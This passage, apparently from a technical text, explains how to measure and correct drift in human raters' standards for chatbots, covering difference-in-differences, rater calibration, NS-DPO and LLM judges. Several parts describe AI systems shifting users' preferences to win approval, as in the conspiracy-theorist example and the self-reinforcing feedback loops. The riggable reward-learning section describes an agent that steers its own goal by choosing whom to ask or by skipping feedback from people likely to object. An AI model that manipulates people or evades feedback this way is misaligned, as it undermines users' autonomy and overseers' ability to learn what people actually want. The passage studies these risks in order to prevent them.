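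$$\underbrace{58 - 60}_{\text{observed: }-2} = \underbrace{(52 - 60)}_{\text{independent: }-8} + \underbrace{(58 - 52)}_{\text{induced: }+6}$$

Something outside the chatbot made raters much stricter, while using the chatbot made them more lenient, perhaps because they got used to its style. These effects largely offset each other, so a developer that surveyed only its own users would see a two-point change and probably conclude that little had happened.

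This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. The groups don't have to start at the same level. If the unexposed raters had gone from 65% to 57%, the estimate of induced drift would still be six points, even though the groups would have been only one point apart in June.

The estimate needs a lot of data because it combines the random error of four approval rates. The developer would need about 2,100 independent verdicts from each group in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point induced drift at the 5% significance level. Detecting a six-point change in a single group would take half as many verdicts per period.

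### Assumptions behind the estimate

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the chatbot, the exposed raters' approval would have changed as much as the unexposed raters' did. People who choose to use a chatbot every day may also be quicker to try its rivals. If their approval would have fallen by 12 points rather than eight without this chatbot, the induced drift is +10. Repeated ratings from before the release help check the assumption, because groups whose approval moved together beforehand are more likely to have kept doing so. They can't prove it, since a new product might later appeal to only one group.

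Trends can also be parallel in raters' thresholds but not in their approval rates. Suppose exposed raters start at 80% approval and unexposed raters at 50%, and everyone's threshold rises equally for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the unexposed raters fall to 42%, the formula $\sigma(q - r)$ puts the exposed raters at about 74%, because fewer of their verdicts were borderline. Subtracting the eight-point drop from the six-point drop would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had made its users two points more lenient. Comparing groups with similar starting approval rates largely avoids this error.

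The unexposed raters also have to stay unexposed. They may read emails that colleagues wrote with the chatbot, or hear friends discuss its mistakes. Suppose this indirect exposure affects them half as much as using the chatbot would. In the example, the independent drift would then be −14 points, and the induced drift would be +12, twice the estimate. Anchors written by the chatbot can also cause some exposure, so the unexposed group should see few of them or judge answers from other sources.

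Finally, the raters who leave must not differ between the groups in ways that affect approval. Suppose half of the raters in each group are lenient and approve 70% of the anchors in January, while the strict half approve 50%. Outside influences then lower every rater's approval by eight points. If three-quarters of the strict raters in the exposed group quit because they dislike the chatbot, the remaining raters approve 58%. This matches the original example, although the chatbot changed nobody's standard. The six-point gap between the groups still counts as induced drift in the pool, but a developer would be wrong to infer that the chatbot's answers had made anyone more lenient.

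### Random assignment

If people are randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, the two groups should have similar tastes, habits and access to rival products. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation.

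Among people who talked to an AI, about 68% had preferred an AI beforehand, and 70% said afterwards that they would choose one in future. Among those who talked to another person, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 46%. The two changes differ by about 19 points, although the preferences of people who talked to an AI hardly changed.

But the comparison group had just confided in a stranger, which could also change preferences. Those who had wanted a human partner found the conversation less supportive than they had expected. The 19 points therefore measure the effect of talking to an AI instead of a stranger, and much of that effect may have come from the stranger. Exclusions, including those for conversations with very few messages, also left the analysis with 89% of the people assigned to an AI but only about 78% of those assigned to confide in a person.

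In another experiment, Shi and colleagues followed 981 people who talked with ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Participants' preferences shifted toward AI and away from people only when the conversations became personal. Both experiments measured whom people want to talk to, so they don't show how much exposure to AI would change raters' judgments of fixed answers.

Researchers can also randomly assign people to different versions of an AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of a chatbot to talk to every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers controlled these traits by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. At first, participants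 rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points, as ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19.

Outside events should have affected all the groups alike, so the versions' behavior explains why the gap narrowed. How much exposure contributed to each trend is less clear. If outside influences made everyone 0.05 points harsher per session, exposure contributed −0.12 for the warmer versions and +0.24 for the colder ones. Participants also rated new conversations each time, so the conversations may have changed as well as the standards.

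A second trial came closer to having an unexposed group, because its 1,506 participants talked to the chatbot only once and returned a month later. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship, whereas four weeks of regular use of the warmer versions in the first trial raised that wish by 5.8 points relative to the colder ones. Completion rates were similar, at 89% for the four-week trial and 87% for the single-conversation trial. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so they don't treat differences between them as causal.

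Developers can separate a lasting change in people from their immediate reaction to a product by giving everyone the same product at the end of an experiment. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google showed two groups of users different search ads for months and then treated both groups the same. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier. An AI developer could give two groups of raters different chatbots for three months, then have both groups judge the same anchors.

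Hohnhold and colleagues also measured the change while the test was still running. Each day they showed the test version to a fresh set of users, who had almost no previous exposure to it, and compared them with long-exposed users. In ten such tests, users' willingness to click gradually approached a new level. If raters adapt in the same way and the AI has caused six points of drift after three months, the drift won't necessarily reach 12 points after six months.

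### Staggered release and new arrivals

A company that doesn't want to withhold its product from anyone can release it in different regions at different times. Suppose a chatbot reaches one region in March, a second in June and a third in September. If raters' standards shift in each region soon after its release, the chatbot is a likely cause. If they shift everywhere in April, when only the first region has the chatbot, an outside influence is more likely. However, companies often choose the order for commercial reasons, and standards in the regions that get a product early may already have been changing faster. Choosing the order at random would reduce this problem.

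In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to estimate how users of Microsoft products adapt to a change. One moves a random group from the old version to the new one partway through a test, then compares it with users who had the new version from the start. Both groups now see the same thing, so a difference reflects how long they have been exposed. The other method works with an ordinary test that has only two groups. It subtracts the gap between them in the first period from the gap in a later one:

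$$(T_{\text{later}} - C_{\text{later}}) - (T_{\text{first}} - C_{\text{first}})$$

$T$ is the average for people with the new version and $C$ is the average for people with the old one. This comparison is easier to run, but a seasonal effect can look like adaptation. If students like a chatbot's long explanations during term and find them tiresome during exams, the gap between $T$ and $C$ will change even if nobody's taste has adapted to the chatbot.

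Early reactions can also mislead. When Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one for a mail app, clicks on the button rose 28% over the whole test, but the increase shrank day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues think many users had clicked expecting the old site and stopped once they learned otherwise. A chatbot might similarly get high ratings in its first weeks because it is new. Grouping people by how many days they have used a product doesn't solve the problem, because those who return most often probably liked it more to begin with.

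A cheaper method is to compare raters who join at different times. Those who join a rating project in June haven't yet spent months judging the chatbot's answers, so the difference between their standards and those of January's newcomers gives an estimate of independent drift. Suppose newcomers approve 60% of the anchors in January and 52% in June, while long-serving raters go from 60% to 58%. The chatbot may have caused the long-serving raters' extra leniency, but so could the practice and fatigue that come from months of rating any chatbot's answers. June's newcomers may also have used the chatbot at home, or be different kinds of people from those who joined in January.

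Comparing experienced and inexperienced raters in the same month controls for changes that affect both equally. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues found that voters who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. Experience may have made them stricter, or people with strict standards may have been more likely to keep voting. Even if experience did make them stricter, that would not show that any one model caused the change, because Arena voters see answers from many models.

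### Trends shared across AI systems

A developer whose raters have all been exposed to the AI can compare how their verdicts on different systems change. If approval of old answers falls by eight points for each of six unrelated chatbots, a change in the raters' surroundings is a simpler explanation than six separate effects of exposure. On Arena, changes in verdicts on pairs of other models accounted for most of the drift in verdicts on each model, which suggests a common cause.

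But an AI can also change how people judge things other than itself. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people spent weeks discussing personal dilemmas with an AI that tended to affirm their views, and this changed how they approached conversations with friends, family and partners. Such an AI can presumably also change what people expect from a rival chatbot.

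Suppose outside influences lower approval of all six chatbots by five points, and heavy use of one of them makes raters three points stricter toward all six. Each chatbot loses eight points. If the popular chatbot's developer subtracts the average loss of the other five from that chatbot's loss, the result is zero. This wrongly suggests that the chatbot caused no drift, when the subtraction has removed the three points it caused along with the five it didn't.

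A trend that affects only one system doesn't prove that the system caused it either. If jokes about foreigners become less acceptable and only one chatbot still tells them, approval of its answers will fall faster, even among people who have never used it. Comparing several systems is therefore most useful when we also compare raters who have had different amounts of exposure to them.

### When everyone uses the system

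If all raters use the chatbot equally, the developer has no estimate of what their approval would have been without it. A two-point fall in approval might combine independent drift of −8 with induced drift of +6, or independent drift of +3 with induced drift of −5, and the developer can't tell which by collecting more ratings from the same people.

Asking people whether their preferences have changed can reveal drift in stated preferences, but not whether AI caused it. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a follow-up to a 2023 study in which people wrote down how they thought an AI should behave. The researchers showed 530 of them their old answers, asked whether these still represented their preferences, and invited changes. People may stand by an old answer to appear consistent. Many participants had also probably used AI in the meantime, and their edits don't show what they would have wanted if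 they hadn't.

A company can preserve a comparison group by withholding a product or its updates from some users from the start. According to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook withholds all the product changes it is testing from one group of users so that it can measure the changes' combined long-term effect. An AI company could do the same with new versions of its chatbot, but if the comparison group keeps using the old version, the comparison measures only the effect of the new versions. Even users with no access to the chatbot would encounter its writing and use rivals that imitate it.

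A developer can also vary the system's behavior on a schedule. Ordinary drift detectors don't show whether a model caused the change they detect, so *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a test for classifiers. The test assigns labels in a fixed pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If a type of case repeatedly becomes more common when the pattern favors it, the labels are probably the cause, because outside influences are unlikely to follow the schedule. For raters, a developer could alternate between a warm and a dry version of a chatbot and check whether the raters' standards change with the version.

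In simulations, the test gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs in which the labels had no influence. It handled most independent drift, but not sudden changes that came more often than the reversals. It also worked less well when a model had already pushed the data to a stable state. Raters who had fully adapted to a chatbot might be hard to test for the same reason, since their standards would no longer be changing. The researchers added the influence to the data themselves because they found no real datasets in which it was known to exist. Using the test in practice would mean deliberately giving some people worse results.

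### Predicting influence before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a recommender system would influence users before it was released. A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show people. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer a user's preferences and predict the next choice. It then simulates how those preferences would develop under a new recommender, by predicting the user's choice from each list the recommender would show and adding that choice to the user's history.

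The researchers compared these simulated changes with "safe shifts", changes they considered unlikely to be harmful. They used two baselines. One assumes that preferences stay as they were at the start. The other assumes that preferences change as they would if a recommender showed people items at random, which the paper calls "natural" shifts. The researchers measured the distance from a baseline by how much someone with the baseline preferences would have valued the chosen items. If a user has come to love the recommended videos but would have disliked them under either baseline, the recommender has probably changed the user's taste.

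They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences could move toward whatever they expected to see. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender had an incentive to move users toward those preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, according to each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
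|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that maximized long-term engagement did best according to users' current preferences, partly because it changed them. Its choices had negative value when judged by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. Penalizing departures from the two baselines largely corrected this but reduced current engagement by 30%. The increase in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained on all three quantities in it.

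Those results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. With the learned model of users, the estimated sums still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But the unpenalized long-term recommender's estimated value under "natural" preferences was +2.05, while the true value was −1.09. Such an estimate might help a developer choose between two systems even if it badly understated how much one of them would influence people.

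It is also doubtful that random recommendations show how preferences would change naturally. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could consider all the available content and fully control how their preferences developed, but no such people exist. Users who see random items still adapt to them, and in the simulation their preferences drifted from where they started. The random baseline therefore shows how preferences change under a different recommender rather than without one. Raters who read randomly selected chatbot answers would also tire, learn and get used to chatbots.

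The choice of baseline would also change the conclusion in the example with exposed raters. These raters moved only two points from their initial standard, which would make the chatbot look nearly harmless, but they moved six points relative to the unexposed group. Using the initial standard would also flag the unexposed raters' eight-point shift, although the chatbot had no influence on them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on the size and speed of the changes that an AI causes, adds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. For example, a teenager's tastes may change a great deal in a year without any influence from AI.

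### When the AI can change what people value

Even a perfect estimate of how much drift the AI caused would not show whether its influence was good. A tutor who teaches a student to recognize bad arguments changes the student's standards too. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues formally modeled this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It specifies the states a system can be in, the actions it can take, how each action changes the state, and a reward function that never changes. The dynamic version adds $\theta$, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what the AI does. A rater's standard would be part of it. Each action can now change both the state $s$ and the person, according to

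$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same action $a$ may therefore earn a different reward depending on who the person has become. The model defines influence by comparing the AI's policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. The AI influences a person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

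where $H$ is the number of steps.

In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates this content at first, so the first exposure gives the AI a reward of −100. Afterwards he likes it, so each further exposure gives +100. If leaving Bob alone gives 0, the AI's total reward for showing him the content is zero after two exposures and positive after three. An AI that maximizes the total approval Bob gives from moment to moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he would have objected at the start.

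The best policy depends on which of Bob's two sets of preferences is used, and the mathematics doesn't determine which should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible answers, which they call notions of alignment, and found that each can either permit unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
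| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Making people easier to please can pay off |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may keep people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person's would have been under inaction | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
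| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Influence that pays off immediately remains attractive |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to justify the choice, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person might come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only option |

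The natural shifts reward is closest to a comparison with unexposed raters, yet it can still encourage influence. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. He would go on wanting this without the AI, so an AI that follows his natural preferences will push him to become a poet. Once he is one, he hates it, so the AI has changed his values by giving him what he would have wanted without it.

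ParetoUD takes the opposite approach to risk, allowing only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. From these, it picks a policy that can't be changed to score higher under one of those reward functions without scoring lower under another. In Bob's case, that leaves only inaction, because his original self objects to any conspiracy content.

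These deliberately simple examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. In some situations there is no conflict, because all the person's possible selves want the same thing. Inaction is also hard to define for a chatbot, since refusing to answer affects people too. But better data would not settle the disagreement between Bob's two selves, because the model already assumes that the AI's designer knows every reward function and how each action would change it.

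## Correcting or following the drift

A developer who has detected drift, and perhaps traced its source, still has to decide which standard the AI should meet, and can't do so from the ratings alone. Subtracting the change from the ratings restores the old standard, while giving recent ratings more weight adopts the new one.

### Which standard should count

Fatigue is the clearest case for correction. If raters accept answers at the end of a shift that they would reject after a night's sleep, they would presumably want the developer to use the verdicts they give when rested. Drift usually needs correcting too when new raters bring an unintended change in standards. If a developer changes vendors to save money, for example, nobody has decided that the new raters' tastes are better, so their arrival is no reason for the chatbot to behave differently.

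Some drift reflects a considered change of norms. If people conclude after long argument that a kind of joke is demeaning, a chatbot that keeps to the old standard will offend its users, and a developer who adjusts ratings to fit that standard overrules the raters' judgment. But norms can also shift through panic or propaganda, so a change isn't worth following merely because it is widespread.

Rising expectations are harder to classify. An answer without sources may have been the best available two years ago, but if every rival now gives sources, users have good reason to want them. Yet an answer that solved someone's problem then would still solve it now. A developer who always raises its standards to match users' expectations may mistake steady progress for failure, and may try to regain approval by adding polish that nobody needs.

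Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should adapt to legitimate changes of mind, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones. But both kinds of change can produce the same choices. Some participants in their kidney-allocation study relied on fewer features as they went on. Their earlier choices are the better guide if they were mentally tired, but their later choices are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Because people can invent reasons afterwards, a developer might also show rested raters two of their conflicting verdicts and ask which one they stand by.

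Collecting more choices of the same kind may not help to infer a rater's new standard, let alone explain it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that tries to learn an unfamiliar rater's preferences from examples in its input, without retraining. The paper proves that this is impossible from choices alone, even with unlimited data, but possible in theory if the examples include how long each choice took. People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times give evidence of preference strength that the choice alone doesn't. However, response times don't show why a preference changed, and they are also affected by fatigue.

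Even when the reason for a change in preference is clear, it may not be clear which preference to follow. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. She may be sincere both times, but the assistant can't honor both requests.

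### Subtracting a period effect

If the developer decides to restore an earlier standard, anchor items show how large the correction should be. Suppose approval of the anchors fell from 80% in January to 72% in June, and raters approve 95% of the chatbot's answers to easy questions in June. Adding back eight points would give an impossible 103%. It is better to make the adjustment on the log-odds:

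$$\ell(p_{\text{adjusted}}) = \ell(p_{\text{June}}) + \ell(a_{\text{Jan}}) - \ell(a_{\text{June}}), \qquad \ell(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the approval rate for the chatbot's answers and $a$ is the rate for the anchors. The formula turns 95% into 97% and 70% into 78%.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift in verdicts on each Arena model by subtracting monthly changes estimated from other models. They recommend dating every absolute verdict and re-anchoring it in this way. The correction works when verdicts on the anchors and on the other answers have drifted alike. A single monthly adjustment would be wrong if raters had become stricter about medicine but not about jokes, and it can't undo a change in how much weight raters give each criterion.

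Subtracting the entire monthly change also removes any shift in norms that the developer wanted to keep. A narrower correction is possible if raters see anchors at random points in every shift. Suppose they approve 76% of the anchors in their first hour and 70% in their eighth, in both January and June. The developer can adjust late verdicts to match early ones and keep any difference between January and June. This corrects for fatigue that builds up within a shift, but not for exhaustion that lasts for months.

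### Calibrating each rater

A monthly adjustment treats all raters alike, which is a poor fit when the roster changes. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, calibrates each rater separately. The method assumes that rater $j$ gives answer $i$ a score of

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_{ji} + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

where $r_{ji}$ is the reward model's score for the answer and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is random error. The offset $\beta_j$ captures how generous the rater is overall. The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward.

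A rater who has scored only a few answers gives an unreliable estimate of both. The method therefore pulls each estimate toward the average for all raters, a technique called shrinkage:

$$\hat\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\, \hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is how much the true slopes vary between raters, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this rater's own slope estimate. If $\tau^2$ is 4 and $V_j$ is 1, the rater's own slope gets 80% of the weight. If $V_j$ is 12, it gets 25%. The same weighting applies to the offsets.

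Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in predicting scores that Raj had held back.

| Calibration | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| Same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

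Calibrating each rater separately, with shrinkage, reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one calibration for everyone. The offsets alone reduced it by 7.46%. When Raj fitted the calibration to the earliest 80% of ratings and tested it on the latest 20%, the reduction was 7.55%, so the differences between raters were fairly stable over the project. A rater whose severity changed later would still need a new calibration.

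The method needs at least five ratings from each rater. With about three, it did worse than a common calibration. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings furthest toward the average, which could obscure the views of underrepresented groups. A separate test on coherence scores grouped ratings by prompt instead of by rater. In that test, the method greatly increased errors for reward models built on two other language models.

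PEBS can adjust for a severe new rater, but it can't change how the reward model ranks answers, because a higher reward always means a higher predicted score as long as the rater's slope is positive. In Raj's test, the reward model predicted 68.34% of choices correctly both with and without individual calibration. If the new raters are specialists who weight accuracy more heavily, the reward model has to learn a different order.

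### Collecting fresh labels

A reward model needs new verdicts to learn a new ranking. The developer can have current raters judge old pairs again, starting with those that involve a trade-off. When raters reverse an earlier verdict, the new label replaces one that would have taught the reward model the old standard.

The timing of feedback also matters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during an interaction favors whatever wins immediate approval, and can mislead when the consequences come later. For example, someone may like a confident travel plan at first but regret following it. A developer trying to follow people's considered standards could therefore ask them to judge an answer again after they have acted on it. But the AI's advice will have had longer to influence them by then, so their later judgment isn't necessarily more independent.

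### Discounting old labels

Relabeling everything is expensive, so Son and colleagues keep the old labels but give them less weight. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), uses their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each answer's score can change over time.

The developer wants the scores at the current time, $T$. Each old choice is evidence about them, but weaker evidence the older it is. NS-DPO therefore multiplies each choice's contribution to the training loss by a discount $\gamma$ for every period that has passed. It infers an answer's score from how much more likely the policy $\pi$ is to produce it than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is. The loss is

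$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}\right)$$

where raters chose $a_i$ over $a_i'$ for prompt $x_i$ at time $t_i$, and $\lambda$ is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With $\gamma = 1$, every label counts equally. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest labels have a weight of 1, those ten periods older have 0.60, and those 50 periods older have 0.08.

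These weights add up to $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so a long history counts as much as about 20 fresh periods. A smaller total lets the model adapt faster but makes its estimates less precise. The table assumes equal numbers of labels in every period and a history of 100 periods.

| Discount per period | Total weight, in periods | Random error, compared with no discount | Periods after a sudden change until new labels have at least half the weight |
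|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.6 times | 14 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3.3 times | 4 |

In the accuracy-and-warmth example, a developer who pooled all labels needed another 23 months of data before the reward model ranked the answers as current raters did. Multiplying each label's weight by 0.95 for every month of its age would cut that to a little over 12 months.

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. Besides the shifts between countries' opinions and between automatic judges, they ran a small test with an artificial preference that rotated between steps 33 and 66 of 100. NS-DPO adapted to the change, and its final accuracy was similar for discounts from 0.5 to 0.9. A method that discarded all data outside a recent window reached about the same accuracy but took longer to train. In a language-model test where labels moved gradually from rewarding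 helpfulness to rewarding safety, NS-DPO beat ordinary training by more than ten percentage points. It also did as well as ordinary training when there was no drift.

These simulations do not show how much the method would help with human raters. In the tests with helpfulness and safety, the researchers also set the discount using the date they had switched the labels. A real developer would have to estimate that date or choose a discount without it.

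For a simple class of policies, Son and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, if the total drift stays within a known limit. This guarantee is weaker than the standard $n^{-1/2}$ rate without drift, so halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

Discounting older verdicts can also do harm when the developer ought to correct the latest change. NS-DPO gives this month's verdicts the most weight even if the raters are exhausted. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting when a change is legitimate and using methods that tolerate noisy labels when it is arbitrary. Choosing between these again requires knowing why the verdicts changed.

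### A fixed model as the judge

A developer could avoid human drift by having a language model do the judging. Fatigue and staff turnover don't affect a frozen model with fixed instructions, so it keeps applying the same standard, but that standard becomes outdated. A model frozen in 2024 would still accept answers that users in 2026 find too shallow, and wouldn't recognize a word that had since become an insult.

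Replacing the judge brings another standard. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the harshest judge scored the same essays 219 points below the most lenient one. All five comparisons between an older model and its successor showed a shift in severity:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
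|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 might have concluded that its students were writing much worse. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. Sonnet 4, for example, became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study. A model with published weights can be kept, but it still becomes outdated.

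Anchors help here too. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average. But it lowered the judges' typical difference from the human score on an individual essay only from 191 points to 160, or to 154 with a method that also adjusted the slope. Having a judge score the same essay repeatedly made its scores more consistent but not much more accurate. Rescoring 20 essays under both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100.

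The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are an imperfect standard. Judging chatbot answers may also produce smaller or larger shifts than marking essays. Even so, a model judge needs the same monitoring as a human one.

### When following drift rewards influence

The main hazard of following drift is that raters' latest approval includes any change the AI caused. In the earlier example, outside influences lowered approval of the anchors by eight points, while use of the chatbot raised it by six. A developer who retrains on the exposed raters' verdicts adopts both changes, and so trains the next chatbot to repeat the previous one's habits as if they were what people want.

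Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyze this loop mathematically. In each round, a model writes several candidates, users pick one, and the next version trains on the picks. Users' preferences then move part of the way toward the new version's output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The vector $w$ describes how much users value each feature, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average of those features in the new model's output, and $\beta$ is how quickly preferences adapt.

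Suppose a model writes warm answers 60% of the time and dry ones 40% of the time. When users compare a warm answer with a dry one, they choose the warm one 55% of the time. If their preferences move halfway toward the model's output in each round, the share of warm answers rises to 62%, 65% and then 68%. By then users choose warm over dry about 58% of the time. The developer sees each version suit users better, but this is partly because the model's answers have shifted users' preferences toward warmth.

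Wei and colleagues prove that a system trained only on users' picks can end up producing a single kind of output. Any kind with a large enough head start can win, so the outcome may depend more on the starting point than on what users would otherwise have preferred. Mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to one stable outcome wherever the system starts. Their proof seems to guarantee this only if users' picks make up less than about a sixth of the training data, or an even smaller share when users have strong preferences. Less reference data may be enough in practice. They also assume that preferences move toward the model's output, but people may instead tire of it.

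Feedback can push a model in one direction even if nobody's preferences change. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates people who tend to choose the model closest to their own politics. Each model then adapts to feedback from the people who chose it. If a model leans slightly left, it attracts more left-leaning users, and their feedback can move it further left. A developer who follows the latest ratings would then be responding to a change in who rates the model, which the model helped to cause.

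Personal assistants face the same problem one user at a time. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a memory of each user's preferences and revises it when they change, for example when someone has a new favorite drink. The revision is useful if the user discovered the drink on their own. But if the agent kept recommending it because it was easy to order, the agent would record its own influence as the user's preference.

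Retraining more often doesn't necessarily stop an AI from reinforcing preferences it created. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, once an AI has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories each time the developer updates the reward model.

### Reward learning that the AI can't influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied how an AI might learn its goal without being able to influence what it learns. Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks a parent which to choose. A career in banking earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and one in medicine earns 1 if medicine is the goal. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, and so choose a goal while appearing to learn one.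 This holds even if asking her reduces the reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process "riggable", because the learner's actions change which goal it can expect to end up with. They call a process "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter. Write $R$ for a possible reward function, $h$ for everything the AI has done and observed, and $\mu$ for a possible state of the world. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ satisfies

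$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The AI's actions can then affect what it knows about the world, but not which goal is right in a given world. For example, if the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact.

The AI can also manipulate the process by not asking. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, it treated banker and doctor as equally likely to be the right career. It went straight for the banker's money without asking. The agent calculated that this was worth 4.9, but under the correct reward function it was worth −0.1. Similarly, an AI that could choose when to request feedback might learn to avoid the people most likely to object.

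Armstrong and colleagues propose a general remedy and illustrate it with an AI told to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour from now "if we had not turned you on". The AI could still put its own message in the envelope, but that would give no information about what people would otherwise have written. For a chatbot, the corresponding target is the standard people would have had without it.

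Ratings from people who haven't been exposed to the chatbot could approximate that target. They would reflect new norms and rising expectations, so the developer could follow drift the chatbot didn't cause without adopting changes it caused in its users. Random sampling error wouldn't make the process influenceable, as long as the chatbot couldn't affect the error.

A panel of people who don't use the chatbot would meet the condition only partly, because some of the chatbot's influence reaches them too. Regularly replacing the panel would limit the buildup of that influence, but an answer can still flatter or mislead someone who sees it only once.

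The developer's discretion is another weakness. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the AI can almost certainly rig it. If a developer sees the panel reject a popular chatbot and then rewrites the guidelines or recruits different people, the chatbot's popularity has changed the goal. Choosing the recruitment rules, questions and schedule in advance would help, but would also make honest mistakes harder to fix.

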